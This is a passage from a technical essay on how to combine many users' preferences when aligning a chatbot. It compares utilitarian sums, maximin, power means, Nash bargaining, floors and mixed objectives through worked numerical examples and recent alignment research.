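This reply doesn't depend on who is in the minority, so it still holds when the same people always lose. It shows that *never* adding up is a mistake, but not that slightly tidier charts for ninety people justify useless charts for ten. Parfit suggested that we side with Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This is his priority view, which still allows adding up. Other philosophers would add up only claims that are roughly comparable in size, which would allow trading 7 against 8 but not the viewers' enjoyment against Jones's agony.

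Utilitarians can also say that many objections to the sum are really complaints about bad measurement. They are right about the Pell Grant and the screen-reader users who lose 50. A developer could record who made each comparison, ask people how much a difference matters, or survey more low-income students. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when users differ in ways nobody has recorded, comparisons of two answers aren't enough and developers need preferences over three.

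*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model that can distinguish more answers also exposes more conflicts between users, so a more powerful model is no substitute for better data. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To fit these preferences, a Bradley–Terry model would have to make the first answer's reward exceed the second's by ln 2, the second's exceed the third's by ln 2, and the third's exceed the first's by ln 2, which is impossible. A cruder model that treats two of the answers as identical avoids this conflict only by ignoring a real difference between them.

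Measuring preferences better also gives users more to gain from exaggerating. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* includes a method for maximising the true sum by averaging users' estimated preferences, which accounts for how strong those preferences are. The paper's strategyproof method, a vote on each question, would drop the chart descriptions by 90 to 10, however much the ten stood to lose.

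Even with perfect measurement and perfect honesty, the sum still favors dropping the descriptions when the ten lose 8 each. For a fixed minority under one shared policy, better measurement can correct training that underestimates their losses, but it doesn't protect them when the majority's small gains really do add up to more.

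## Power means and the Nash product

Maximizing the sum drops the chart descriptions because a point of reward counts the same whoever gets it. Under maximin, a point counts only if it goes to the worst-off user. A compromise is to count everyone's gains but give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Power means are the standard way to do this, and the sum and maximin both belong to this family.

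### One family with both rules in it

If every user's reward is positive, the power mean with exponent $\rho \le 1$ is

$$M_\rho(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the power mean is the average. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the users' rewards, and as $\rho$ approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest reward. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes that lowering $\rho$ never raises the mean of a fixed list of rewards. The mean falls fastest when the rewards are unequal. In the mortgage example, the brief answer's rewards of 9, 8 and 1 have a mean of 6.00 at $\rho = 1$, 4.16 at $\rho = 0$ and 2.43 at $\rho = -1$. The explained answer's rewards of 5, 5 and 4 have means of 4.67, 4.64 and 4.62 at the same values, so it overtakes the brief answer before $\rho$ reaches 0.

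Policies that maximise $M_\rho$ also maximise $\sum_i u_i^\rho/\rho$, and differentiating this sum gives the weight on a small gain to user $i$:

$$w_i = u_i^{\rho-1}$$

A user with half as much reward as another therefore gets $2^{1-\rho}$ times the weight, which is 2 at $\rho = 0$, 4 at $\rho = -1$ and 64 at $\rho = -5$. A developer could train with these weights by repeatedly estimating everyone's average reward under the current policy, computing the weights, and taking a training step on the weighted sum. MaxMin-RLHF's loop is the extreme case, in which the lowest group has all the weight.

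The moral argument for such weights is Parfit's priority view, so philosophers call rules of this kind prioritarian. Unlike maximin, a power mean with a finite exponent always rises when a better-off user gains, so it satisfies strong Pareto and never permits levelling down. Unlike the sum, it also rises when a point moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one, provided the two don't change places.

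A utilitarian could reply that a good measure of wellbeing already accounts for diminishing returns, so weighting it again counts them twice. Prioritarians accept the extra weight as a moral judgement. The utilitarian's reply is weaker for a chatbot, because rewards fitted to comparisons are log-odds and nobody has shown that they measure wellbeing.

### The earlier examples at different exponents

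In the insatiable user example, policy P gives user A a reward of 0.12 and user B 0.20, while policy Q gives them 0.10 and 0.90. At $\rho = 0$ the means are 0.155 for P and 0.300 for Q, so the rule chooses Q. It still chooses Q at $\rho = -1.7$, but at $\rho = -1.8$ it switches to P, which gives user A 0.02 more and user B 0.70 less.

The switch is more gradual if the developer can mix the policies. The rule then uses only Q down to about $\rho = -0.6$, and only P below about $-6$. At $\rho = -1.8$ it uses Q 29% of the time, which leaves B with 0.41.

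In the utility monster example, Common gave 99 users a reward of 1 and the hundredth user 0, while Special gave the 99 users 0 and the hundredth 150. Both policies give someone a reward of zero, so both have a geometric mean of zero and it can't distinguish between them. If we add 1 to every reward, Common wins at any exponent of 0.88 or lower. A larger reward for the hundredth user could still make Special win at some of these exponents, but at $\rho = 0$ it would have to be more than $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Below about $\rho = -0.015$, no reward is large enough, because $u^\rho/\rho$ can't rise above zero when $\rho$ is negative, which limits how much the hundredth user's gain can count.

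To see how the power-mean rule treats an overridden minority, suppose every user has a reward of 10 while the chatbot describes its charts. Dropping the descriptions raises most users' rewards to 11 but lowers the rewards of the ten who use screen readers to 2. With ninety users in the majority, the rule keeps the descriptions at any exponent of 0.82 or lower. The last column of the table shows how large the majority must be for the rule to drop them.

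| Exponent | P or Q | Common or Special | Majority needed to override the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | Q | Special | 81 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | Q | Common | 169 |
| −1 | Q | Common | 441 |
| −5 | P | Common | About 82,400 |
| Minus infinity (lowest reward) | P | Tie | No number is enough |

A power mean with an exponent between 0 and −1 looks like a good compromise here. It limits the utility monster's influence, protects the ten from the ninety others, and doesn't sacrifice B for A.

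This depends heavily on where zero is. If everyone starts at 100 instead of 10, dropping the descriptions takes the majority to 101 and the ten to 92. The gains and losses are unchanged, but the rule now drops the descriptions at $\rho = 0$ and even at $\rho = -1$, because 92 is proportionally only slightly worse than 101. The sum needs a common unit and maximin needs comparable levels, but most power means in between need both a common unit and a meaningful zero. That is more than either extreme requires and more than comparisons of answers can establish.

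The weights also depend on a user's overall reward rather than on how serious the particular loss is. If the ten had started at 30 because they liked everything else about the chatbot, maximizing the geometric mean would remove their descriptions. No exponent helps people who don't want to give everything to the negative utility monster, which is worse off than everyone else and also gains more from each resource.

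### Averaging before or after the transformation

A developer can apply the power to each user's average reward under a policy or to the reward from each answer before averaging, and these are different rules. Suppose one answer gives two users rewards of 4 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 4. Choosing between the answers by coin toss gives each user 2.5 on average, so the product of the averages is 6.25. But each answer has a product of 4, so a rule that scores answers one at a time scores the coin toss no higher than either answer.

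*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging each user's rewards before computing welfare, because averaging the welfare of individual outcomes can't guarantee fair treatment over time. Averaging rewards first also avoids favouring a policy that gives every user a lower average reward. Suppose one policy gives every user 9 for half its answers and 1 for the rest, an average of 5, while a second always gives everyone 4. Taking the logarithm of each reward before averaging favours the second policy.

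Taking averages first violates the expected-utility premise of Harsanyi's theorem, as maximin does, because the rule can rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. It is also harder to implement. A welfare function of average rewards doesn't reduce to one fixed score per answer, so the developer has to keep updating the weights.

### The Nash product

The geometric mean has a property that no other power mean has. If we multiply one user's rewards by a positive constant, every policy's product is multiplied by the same constant and the ranking stays the same. The economist John Nash used this in his theory of bargaining, where the parties start from what each would get if they failed to agree. Writing $d_i$ for that baseline, the Nash product is

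$$\prod_{i=1}^n \left(u_i(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

taken over policies that leave nobody below the baseline.

If the baseline is the user's reward under some fixed policy, adding a constant to all of that user's rewards makes no difference either, because it raises $u_i$ and $d_i$ equally. So the Nash product selects the same policy whether Ana cares a little and chooses carefully or cares ten times as much and chooses carelessly, two cases that comparison data can't distinguish. This is consistent with the classical result that no acceptable rule can rank policies from that information alone, because the Nash product also gives one policy a special role as the baseline, and somebody has to choose that policy.

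Monsters of scale therefore disappear. With a baseline of −1 for everyone in the monster example, Common's product is $2^{99} \times 1$ and Special's is $1^{99} \times 151$. Multiplying all of the hundredth user's rewards and their baseline by a thousand gives $2^{99} \times 1{,}000$ and $151{,}000$, and the ratio hasn't changed. What counts is the proportion by which each user's gain changes. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) states the condition for the best policy $\pi^*$, with rewards measured from the baseline. For every alternative $\pi$,

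$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(\pi) - u_i(\pi^*)}{u_i(\pi^*)} \le 0$$

With a baseline of zero, moving from Q to P raises A's reward by 20% and lowers B's by 78%. These changes sum to −58%, so Q is the better choice.

Ignoring the scale of people's utilities can leave those who are easily satisfied with less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie. One person's utility equals their share, $x$, and the other, who is averse to risk, has a utility of $\sqrt{1-x}$. The Nash product is largest when the first person gets two thirds of the pie. The second gets only a third because the first few slices satisfy them so quickly. Another bargaining rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained, which here means 62% and 38% of the pie. It is hard to justify giving people less because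 they are easily satisfied, and giving more to people who are hard to satisfy leads back to the problem of the insatiable user.

### Choosing the baseline

Each user's weight under the Nash product is one divided by their gain over the baseline. A user who has gained 0.001 gets a thousand times the weight of a user who has gained 1. The next table shows what happens as A's baseline rises, with B's fixed at zero.

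| A's baseline | Product under P | Product under Q | Choice | Share of Q if mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0900 | Q | 100% |
| 0.090 | 0.0060 | 0.0090 | Q | 61% |
| 0.095 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | P | 48% |
| 0.110 | 0.0020 | Not allowed | P | 11% |

Raising A's baseline from 0.090 to 0.095 reverses the choice and lowers B's reward by 0.70. At 0.110, Q would leave A below the baseline, so A would effectively have a veto over Q. The Nash product solves the problem of users whose rewards are on a large scale, but a user with almost nothing to gain now causes the same problem as the insatiable user.

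The reference policy is a natural baseline because it is what users would have if the developer changed nothing, its rewards are easy to estimate, and using it leaves nobody worse off than before. But if the reference policy mixes P and Q equally, any change makes either A or B worse off, so A's loss of 0.01 is enough to block a move to Q.

When some changes benefit everyone, the baseline determines how users share the benefits. In the mortgage example, suppose the reference policy gives the brief answer 50% of the time, the explained answer 10% and the padded answer 40%. Ana's average reward is then 6.6, Ben's is 6.1 and Cleo's is 2.5. Here are the best mixtures for three baselines, without a KL penalty.

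| Baseline | Brief | Explained | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 46% | 54% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Zero for everyone | 41% | 59% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Refusing to answer (−1, −2 and 1) | 6% | 94% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

All three mixtures eliminate the padded answer, which maximin did not require. But with the reference policy as the baseline, Cleo gains very little, because that policy already suited Ana and Ben and the rule protects what they had. If refusal is the baseline, the brief answer gives Cleo no gain, so her weight rises sharply as that answer's share of the mixture grows. Someone who thinks the reference policy was unfair to Cleo has no reason to accept it as the baseline.

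Another option, which Park and colleagues mention, is to measure each user's gains from that user's own lowest reward. This needs no reference policy, but when there are only two options, it removes all information about how much each user has at stake. P and Q then each have a product of zero, and the best mixture is half and half, although B has 35 times as much to lose as A. In general, the policy chooses each of the two options with a probability equal to the share of users who prefer it. If 60 users slightly dislike metric conversions in recipes and 40 can't cook without them, the chatbot includes conversions 40% of the time. That is better for the minority than the majority vote produced by normalising everyone's range, but a sensible developer would include the conversions every time.

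Implementations have to avoid dividing by a gain of zero, and how they do so affects the weights. *TriAlign* (2026), which trains a language model with a Nash product across social groups, adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to each group's reward. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a group at zero gets about 100 times the weight of a group at 1, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$, about 1,000 times. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests a training method that sets its weights by Nash bargaining between qualities of an answer, not between users, and caps each weight. Both papers give numerical stability as the reason for these numbers, but in a rule for combining users, they would also determine how much everyone else can lose to help a group that has barely gained.

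### Training with many users' rewards

Researchers had tested power means with real people before MaxMin-RLHF. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 16 candidate statements for each group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and the system chose the statement with the highest power mean of these predictions. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the chosen statements to those of a model that had only been prompted.

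However, the choice of exponent made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement. The rules can only select different statements when some candidate pleases most of the group at one member's expense. Such candidates may have been rare, because all 16 came from one model that was given every opinion and the goal of finding common ground.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, supplied much of the theory for training on several users' rewards. They record which party (a person or group) made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each party. These rewards depend on a small set of shared features, so everyone's data helps to estimate those features. They then choose the policy that maximises the average, the Nash product or the minimum of the parties' rewards, assuming the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. The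 bound on the shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party under all three rules, so limited data gives little reason to prefer one rule to another.

The method was tested in simulations with 24 parties and 729 possible policies, not on a language model. It came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party separately or pooling all the comparisons. Pooling stayed well short of the best product no matter how much data there was.

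To keep rewards positive, Zhong and colleagues add the same constant $C_0$ to all of them, and acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy. In a variation on one of their examples, answer X gives two parties rewards of 1 and 0, and a compromise gives each of them 0.45. With $C_0 = 2$, the products are 6.00 for X and 6.0025 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. With $C_0 = 3$, they are 12 and 11.90, so X wins. As the constant grows, equal absolute changes in reward become nearly equal proportional changes, and the Nash product behaves more like the sum. A developer who picks a large constant to make sure rewards stay positive therefore ends up close to utilitarianism.

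Park and colleagues avoid that particular problem with a different family:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This formula approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards now changes nothing, but multiplying them all by the same number does. For example, the formula switches from Q to P between $\alpha = -14$ and $\alpha = -15$, but if all the rewards were 100 times larger, it would switch between $-0.14$ and $-0.15$. Adding a constant to only one user's rewards still changes that user's weight. The formula also has the drawback of ignoring averages, because it applies to each answer separately.

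Park and colleagues prove that, under a standard model of choice, their family is equivalent to a way of combining users' choice probabilities directly. At $\alpha = 0$, the combined probability of an answer is proportional to the geometric mean of the users' probabilities. This is the utilitarian sum, although it resembles the Nash product. Each user's probability is proportional to the exponential of their reward, so multiplying the probabilities adds the rewards.

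More recent work extends these methods. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reduces the computation needed for power-mean training and lets different groups have different exponents. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a method for learning a policy with a high Nash product while still collecting comparisons from several users.

### Transforming rewards for different qualities

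Much of the practical evidence for concave rules, which make each further gain count for less, comes from combining qualities of an answer instead of users. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward by

$$\log \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on both, if the two judgements are independent.

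Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have almost the same total. If the two answers started out equally likely, a policy trained on the transformed rewards at $\beta = 1$ is about 1.8 times as likely to produce the balanced one. The transformation also gives little reward for improving a quality that is already good enough. Raising a chance from 99% to 99.9% makes the policy about 10 times as likely to produce the answer, relative to others, with raw rewards, but only about 1.01 times as likely with transformed ones.

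The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. Training on the transformed rewards worked better than training on the best weighted sum of raw rewards, whether it moved the policy a little or a lot. It also made the model exploit the reward model less, for example by turning fewer answers into lists or telling people to see a professional less often.

The choice of reference was essential. For harmlessness, a polite refusal worked well enough as the reference. For training on helpfulness alone, the reference was set near the 85th percentile of 64 answers per prompt, sampled from the model before preference training. Using zero for every prompt made results worse than no transformation, which makes sense because the zero point of a fitted reward is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt.

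Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value goods. More is always better, but each extra unit adds less, the added value vanishes when someone already has a great deal, and it becomes infinite as they approach having nothing. Their transformation has a threshold $\tau$. In the version they settled on,

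$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ 2\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 0$. A reward of 3 becomes 1.39, and a reward of −3 becomes −6. Below the threshold, the slope stays at 2 instead of becoming infinite, so the transformation drops the last Inada condition.

They transformed only the harmlessness reward, added the ordinary helpfulness reward, and trained Gemma 2B on the result. With another language model as the judge, their model beat one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. The 75% overstates the improvement because many harmlessness comparisons were ties. Combined with the reported average preference of 0.61, it implies that their model won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons, lost about a ninth and tied the rest.

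In the 2026 version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues report the effects of removing parts of the formula. Helpfulness fell sharply without the extra penalty below the threshold, because the model often avoided answering. Removing the logarithm above the threshold changed little. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the penalty for very low scores.

Neither paper tests the transformation on users who disagree. Requiring an answer to be both helpful and safe makes sense, because a helpful but dangerous answer is a bad one, but it is much less clear that an answer has to please every user. Still, the log-sigmoid formula usefully limits how much weight a badly off user can get, which the Nash product does not. Its slope is one half at the reference and never more than 1, so falling far below the reference at most doubles a user's weight. A developer who chose by the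 formula's sum over users would pick Q over P with the earlier reference mixture as the reference point, keep the chart descriptions if users already had them, and choose Common over Special if everyone's reference reward were zero.

The formula limits how much a gain can count, but not how much a loss can. If the hundredth user would lose 150 under Common instead of gaining 150 under Special, the formula chooses Special. That may be right if the loss is real, but the formula doesn't protect against a user who exaggerates losses or a reward model that overestimates them.

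### Deciding whose feedback to collect

A developer can also use a power mean earlier in the process, to decide whose preferences to study. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons and has a language model guess the rest. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues score each person by how accurately the training labels match their preferences, and call this score $U_i$. They then buy the label that adds most to a power-mean objective. Leaving out any extra priority that the developer gives to particular groups, the value of a label is roughly the expected improvement in accuracy multiplied by

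$$(U_i + \epsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

This does combine people, though they are simulated personas and survey respondents. But each person's weight depends on how well the data represents them rather than how well the chatbot serves them, so someone whose tastes are easy to guess gets little extra weight even if every answer disappoints them.

On four collections of personas, the method produced more accurate labels than five alternatives, both on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Changing the exponent $\rho$ from 1 to −5 improved accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points when all personas had equal priority. After the policy had trained on the labels, changing the welfare settings shifted each measure of how well it predicted the training personas' preferences by at most 0.13 points. The method beat choosing labels at random by at least 0.37 points.

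The formula's inputs help explain this. In the African collection, the average persona started with a score of about 0.82 and the worst-represented tenth with about 0.77. Ding and colleagues set the added constant $\epsilon$ to 0.5, so even at $\rho = -5$ a persona at 0.77 gets only about 25% more weight than one at 0.82. Without the constant, it would get about 44% more. A power mean whose exponent seems close to maximin can therefore behave much like an average when all the scores are far from zero and close together.

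## Floors, mixed objectives and limits on adding up

A power mean is hard to explain to the people it affects, because an exponent of −5 means little on its own and its effect depends on how far users' rewards are from zero. A developer can build a compromise that is easier to explain by mixing maximin with the utilitarian sum, guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or restricting which gains the sum can count. Each approach handles some of the earlier cases well but brings back at least one failure.

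### Mixing the average with the minimum

The simplest compromise gives a weight $\chi$, between 0 and 1, to the worst-off user's reward and the rest to the average:

$$W_\chi(\pi) = (1-\chi)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(\pi) + \chi \min_i u_i(\pi)$$

In the insatiable user example, policy P gives users A and B rewards of 0.12 and 0.20, while Q gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Moving from Q to P raises the lowest reward by 0.02 and lowers the average by 0.34, so the rule picks P only if $0.02\chi > 0.34(1-\chi)$, which requires a weight $\chi$ above about 0.94.

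A far smaller weight protects the screen-reader users. If everyone starts at 10, dropping the chart descriptions raises ninety users to 11 and lowers ten to 2. The average rises by 0.1 and the minimum falls by 8, so any weight above about 0.012 keeps the descriptions. Any weight in the wide range between 0.012 and 0.94 therefore gives a sensible answer in both cases.

Ramesh and colleagues propose the same idea for GR-DPO, their method of training on whichever group has the highest loss. The mixed objective is

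$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

where $L_g$ is group $g$'s average loss and the developer chooses the weights $\mu_g$. This helps with the group that chooses by tossing a coin, whose loss no policy can reduce. With two equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.9$, the other group always keeps at least 5% of the training weight, so serving it better still improves the objective.

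Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work and report no experiments with different values. Their results give some reason to want a mixture, though. In some tests on artificial data, a worst-case method with a squared loss predicted the worst-off group's choices better than ordinary training did, but it was worse at picking good answers. They attribute this to overfitting.

Choosing the weight amounts to choosing an exchange rate. Under $W_\chi$, a point for the worst-off user counts as much as

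$$1 + \frac{n\chi}{1-\chi}$$

points for anyone else. With two users and a weight of 0.94, this is close to 35, the number of units B loses for each unit A gains. But the rate also depends on the number of users. At $\chi = 0.5$ it is 3 for two users and 101 for a hundred, so a developer who tunes the weight on a small test group and then keeps it for a large population has changed the rule.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, mix the minimum with the sum instead of the average, and complain that it is unclear how to choose the weight. Their complaint seems slightly overstated. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the minimum, one point for the worst-off user is worth $1/(1-\lambda)$ points for someone else, however many users there are. People can at least argue about whether that number should be, say, three.

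A more serious problem is that only the single lowest reward gets extra weight. Suppose one more user writes in a language the model handles badly and gets a reward of 1 whether or not the charts have descriptions. The minimum is then 1 either way, so the ten users lose their protection because of someone the decision doesn't affect. The choice now depends only on the average, which is higher without the descriptions, so they are dropped at every weight on the minimum below 1.

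Deschamps and Gevers's theorem shows that any rule other than leximin and the sum must break one of their conditions. The mixture breaks the condition that people whose rewards don't change must not affect the choice.

Mixed objectives are also vulnerable to utility monsters. Suppose Common gives 99 users 1 each and Special gives the hundredth user 150. Both have a minimum of zero, so a developer who has to choose one outright picks Special at any weight on the minimum below 1. If the developer can randomise, a weight above 0.34 keeps Special's share below 1%. But if the hundredth user's gain were 15,000, the weight would have to exceed 0.99 to do the same.

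### Guaranteeing a floor

A floor fixes the reward that the worst-off user must get and leaves the exchange rate open. The developer maximises the average subject to a minimum $f$ for everyone:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(\pi) \ge f \text{ for every } i$$

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum acceptable rates for classifiers, which are floors of this kind. In the insatiable user example, a floor of 0.11 rules out Q, so the developer must choose P, which gives B 0.70 less than Q would. Mixing the two policies reduces this loss.

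| Floor | Best mixture | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Q only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.11 | Half P, half Q | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.12 | P only | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | None meets the floor | – | – |

As the floor rises from 0.10 to 0.12, B loses 0.35 for each 0.01 that A gains. The floor would require the same change if B lost 35, because the constraint doesn't depend on the size of B's loss. A floor therefore avoids the problem of the insatiable user only if that user is already above it. No policy can meet a floor above 0.12, the lowest reward under the maximin policy, so a developer has to estimate that figure before promising a floor.

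The limit $\gamma$ that Diana and colleagues put on every group's error works in the same way. They point out that a slightly looser limit can sometimes reduce overall error a great deal. In each round, their algorithm trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' errors, in which group $k$'s weight is its population share $p_k$ plus a surcharge $\lambda_k$. It then updates the surcharge:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(\lambda_k + \eta\,(\epsilon_k - \gamma),\; 0\right)$$

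Here $\epsilon_k$ is the group's error and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has an error of 0.35 when the limit is 0.30. With a step size of 1, its surcharge grows by 0.05 a round, so after ten rounds at that error its weight has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. The surcharge shrinks once the error falls below the limit. If the group can't reach the limit, the surcharge keeps growing and the group comes to dominate training, as the insatiable user does under maximin.

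The limit is useful when maximin has a trivial solution. If only false alarms count as errors, a classifier that never raises an alarm has a perfect worst-case score. Diana and colleagues' version minimises overall error while capping each group's false alarms, so the classifier still has to detect something. Similarly, a chatbot scored only on harmlessness could satisfy maximin by refusing every request.

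Floors are also less certain for small groups. Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's error in the training data and its error on new cases shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's sample size. A group with 100 examples has about ten times the margin of error of one with 10,000. A floor meant to protect the smaller group may therefore hold in training but fail in use.

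Above the floor, the outcome still depends only on the sum. A floor of 5 protects the screen-reader users from a majority of any size if losing the descriptions takes them from 10 to 2, but not if it takes them from 30 to 22, because they stay above the floor. A utility monster can also take everything above the floor. With a floor of 0.2, for example, the best mixture of Common and Special leaves 99 users with exactly 0.2 each and gives the hundredth 120.

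### What groups of students chose

Floors have some experimental support as a principle of fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions about what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. They brought together groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw and offered them four principles for distributing income:

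- maximise the lowest income;
- maximise the average;
- maximise the average once everyone has a minimum income, which the group must specify;
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a limit, which the group must also specify.

In the basic design, the students read about the principles, passed a test on them and made four practice choices for small sums of money. Then they discussed the principles as a group for about 25 minutes on average. If they agreed unanimously, their principle determined which income distributions the researchers could draw from, and each student got a random place in the one they drew. If they didn't agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

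One practice problem shows what was at stake. The distribution with the highest minimum gave the poorest class $15,000 and the richest $21,000. Another gave them $14,000 and $31,000. (Students received a dollar for every $10,000.)

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income, ten chose to maximise the average, and about three-quarters chose a floor. When the rules required unanimity, every group reached agreement except seven in Poland, where the researchers had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes, before the groups had time to deliberate. In some versions, the researchers reduced the lowest incomes further or presented the payments as losses from a $40 credit. Both changes should have drawn more attention to the worst outcome and made maximin more attractive.

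| University | Groups choosing a numerical floor | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The North American floors were modest. Every distribution in the practice problem gave the poorest class at least $12,000, so an $11,000 floor would have excluded none of them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments for maximin really supported "insuring against utter calamity". People insure their houses against fire, but they don't spend everything they have to improve the worst case slightly.

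The experiments are good evidence against the prediction that people who don't know their place in a distribution would choose maximin, but weaker evidence that floors are fair. The students may have chosen a floor to protect themselves from a bad outcome, or because it was an obvious compromise for a group that had to agree. Many also argued that people need an incentive to work, a concern with no clear counterpart when a developer decides how a chatbot's behaviour should serve different users. Preferences may also depend on what is being distributed. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, cite evidence that most people find maximin the most acceptable policy for health, though not when it takes too much from everyone else.

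### Switching to the sum when help costs too much

Hooker and Williams turned that qualification into a rule. It follows maximin while people's rewards are close together and switches to the sum once they are far apart. For two people,

$$F(u_1,u_2) = \begin{cases} u_1+u_2 & \text{if } |u_1-u_2| \ge \Delta \\ 2\min(u_1,u_2)+\Delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The extra $\Delta$ in the second line prevents a jump at the point where the rule switches. Hooker and Williams have in mind a patient who is very hard to treat. Giving two patients equal health might take a huge sacrifice from the one who responds well, and past some point the rule no longer requires it. With $\Delta = 0.5$, policy Q scores 1.00 and P scores 0.74, so the rule chooses Q and B keeps 0.90. It would choose P only if $\Delta$ were above 0.76.

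$\Delta$ has the same units as the rewards, unlike a weight or an exponent. Hooker and Williams suggest working out the results of several values of $\Delta$ in typical cases, asking the people affected which results they prefer, and then applying the chosen value consistently. This procedure is sensible, and a developer could use it to set the parameter of almost any rule described here.

Oddly, the rule stops giving a person priority when they fall far behind. With $\Delta = 3$, it ranks (4.1, 4.1) above (4, 6), so it takes 1.9 from one person to give the other 0.1. But it also ranks (1, 9) above (2, 7.9), so it does not take 1.1 from someone at 9 to give 1 to someone at 1. If inequality gives the worse-off person a claim to help, that claim should be stronger in the second case.

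With more than two people, the formula becomes

$$F(u) = (n-1)\Delta + n\,u_{\min} + \sum_{i=1}^n \max(u_i - u_{\min} - \Delta,\; 0)$$

The rule treats everyone within $\Delta$ of the worst-off person as equally badly off. Chen and Hooker object that only the lowest reward among these people then affects the result. The rule can even reject a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. With $\Delta = 3$, it ranks (0, 1, 5) above (0, 2, 4), because it counts the point the third person loses but not the point the second person gains.

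This can leave a minority worse protected than under the sum. Suppose one user always gets 1, fifty users would gain 1 from dropping the chart descriptions, and the ten screen-reader users would fall from 10 to 2. Under the sum, the descriptions stay, because the loss of 80 exceeds the gain of 50. With $\Delta = 5$, Hooker and Williams's rule ignores changes below a reward level of 6, so each fall from 10 to 2 counts as a loss of 4 instead of 8. The total counted loss is then 40, which is less than the gain of 50, so the descriptions are dropped.

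Chen and Hooker's repair first uses the formula above to settle the lowest reward, then maximises a second function that gives priority to the second lowest, and so on. Once the next person is more than $\Delta$ above the worst-off, the sum decides the remaining rewards. In the chart example, the second step keeps the descriptions. The repair took at most 18 seconds per value of $\Delta$ on problems of healthcare funding and emergency shelters, but training a language model in several such stages would take much more computation.

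Neither version reliably stops a utility monster. Hooker and Williams's rule ranks Special above Common for any $\Delta$ below 150, and Chen and Hooker's does so for any $\Delta$ below 51. Both rules fully count every point that is more than $\Delta$ above the lowest reward, so a larger gain for the hundredth user would raise both limits.

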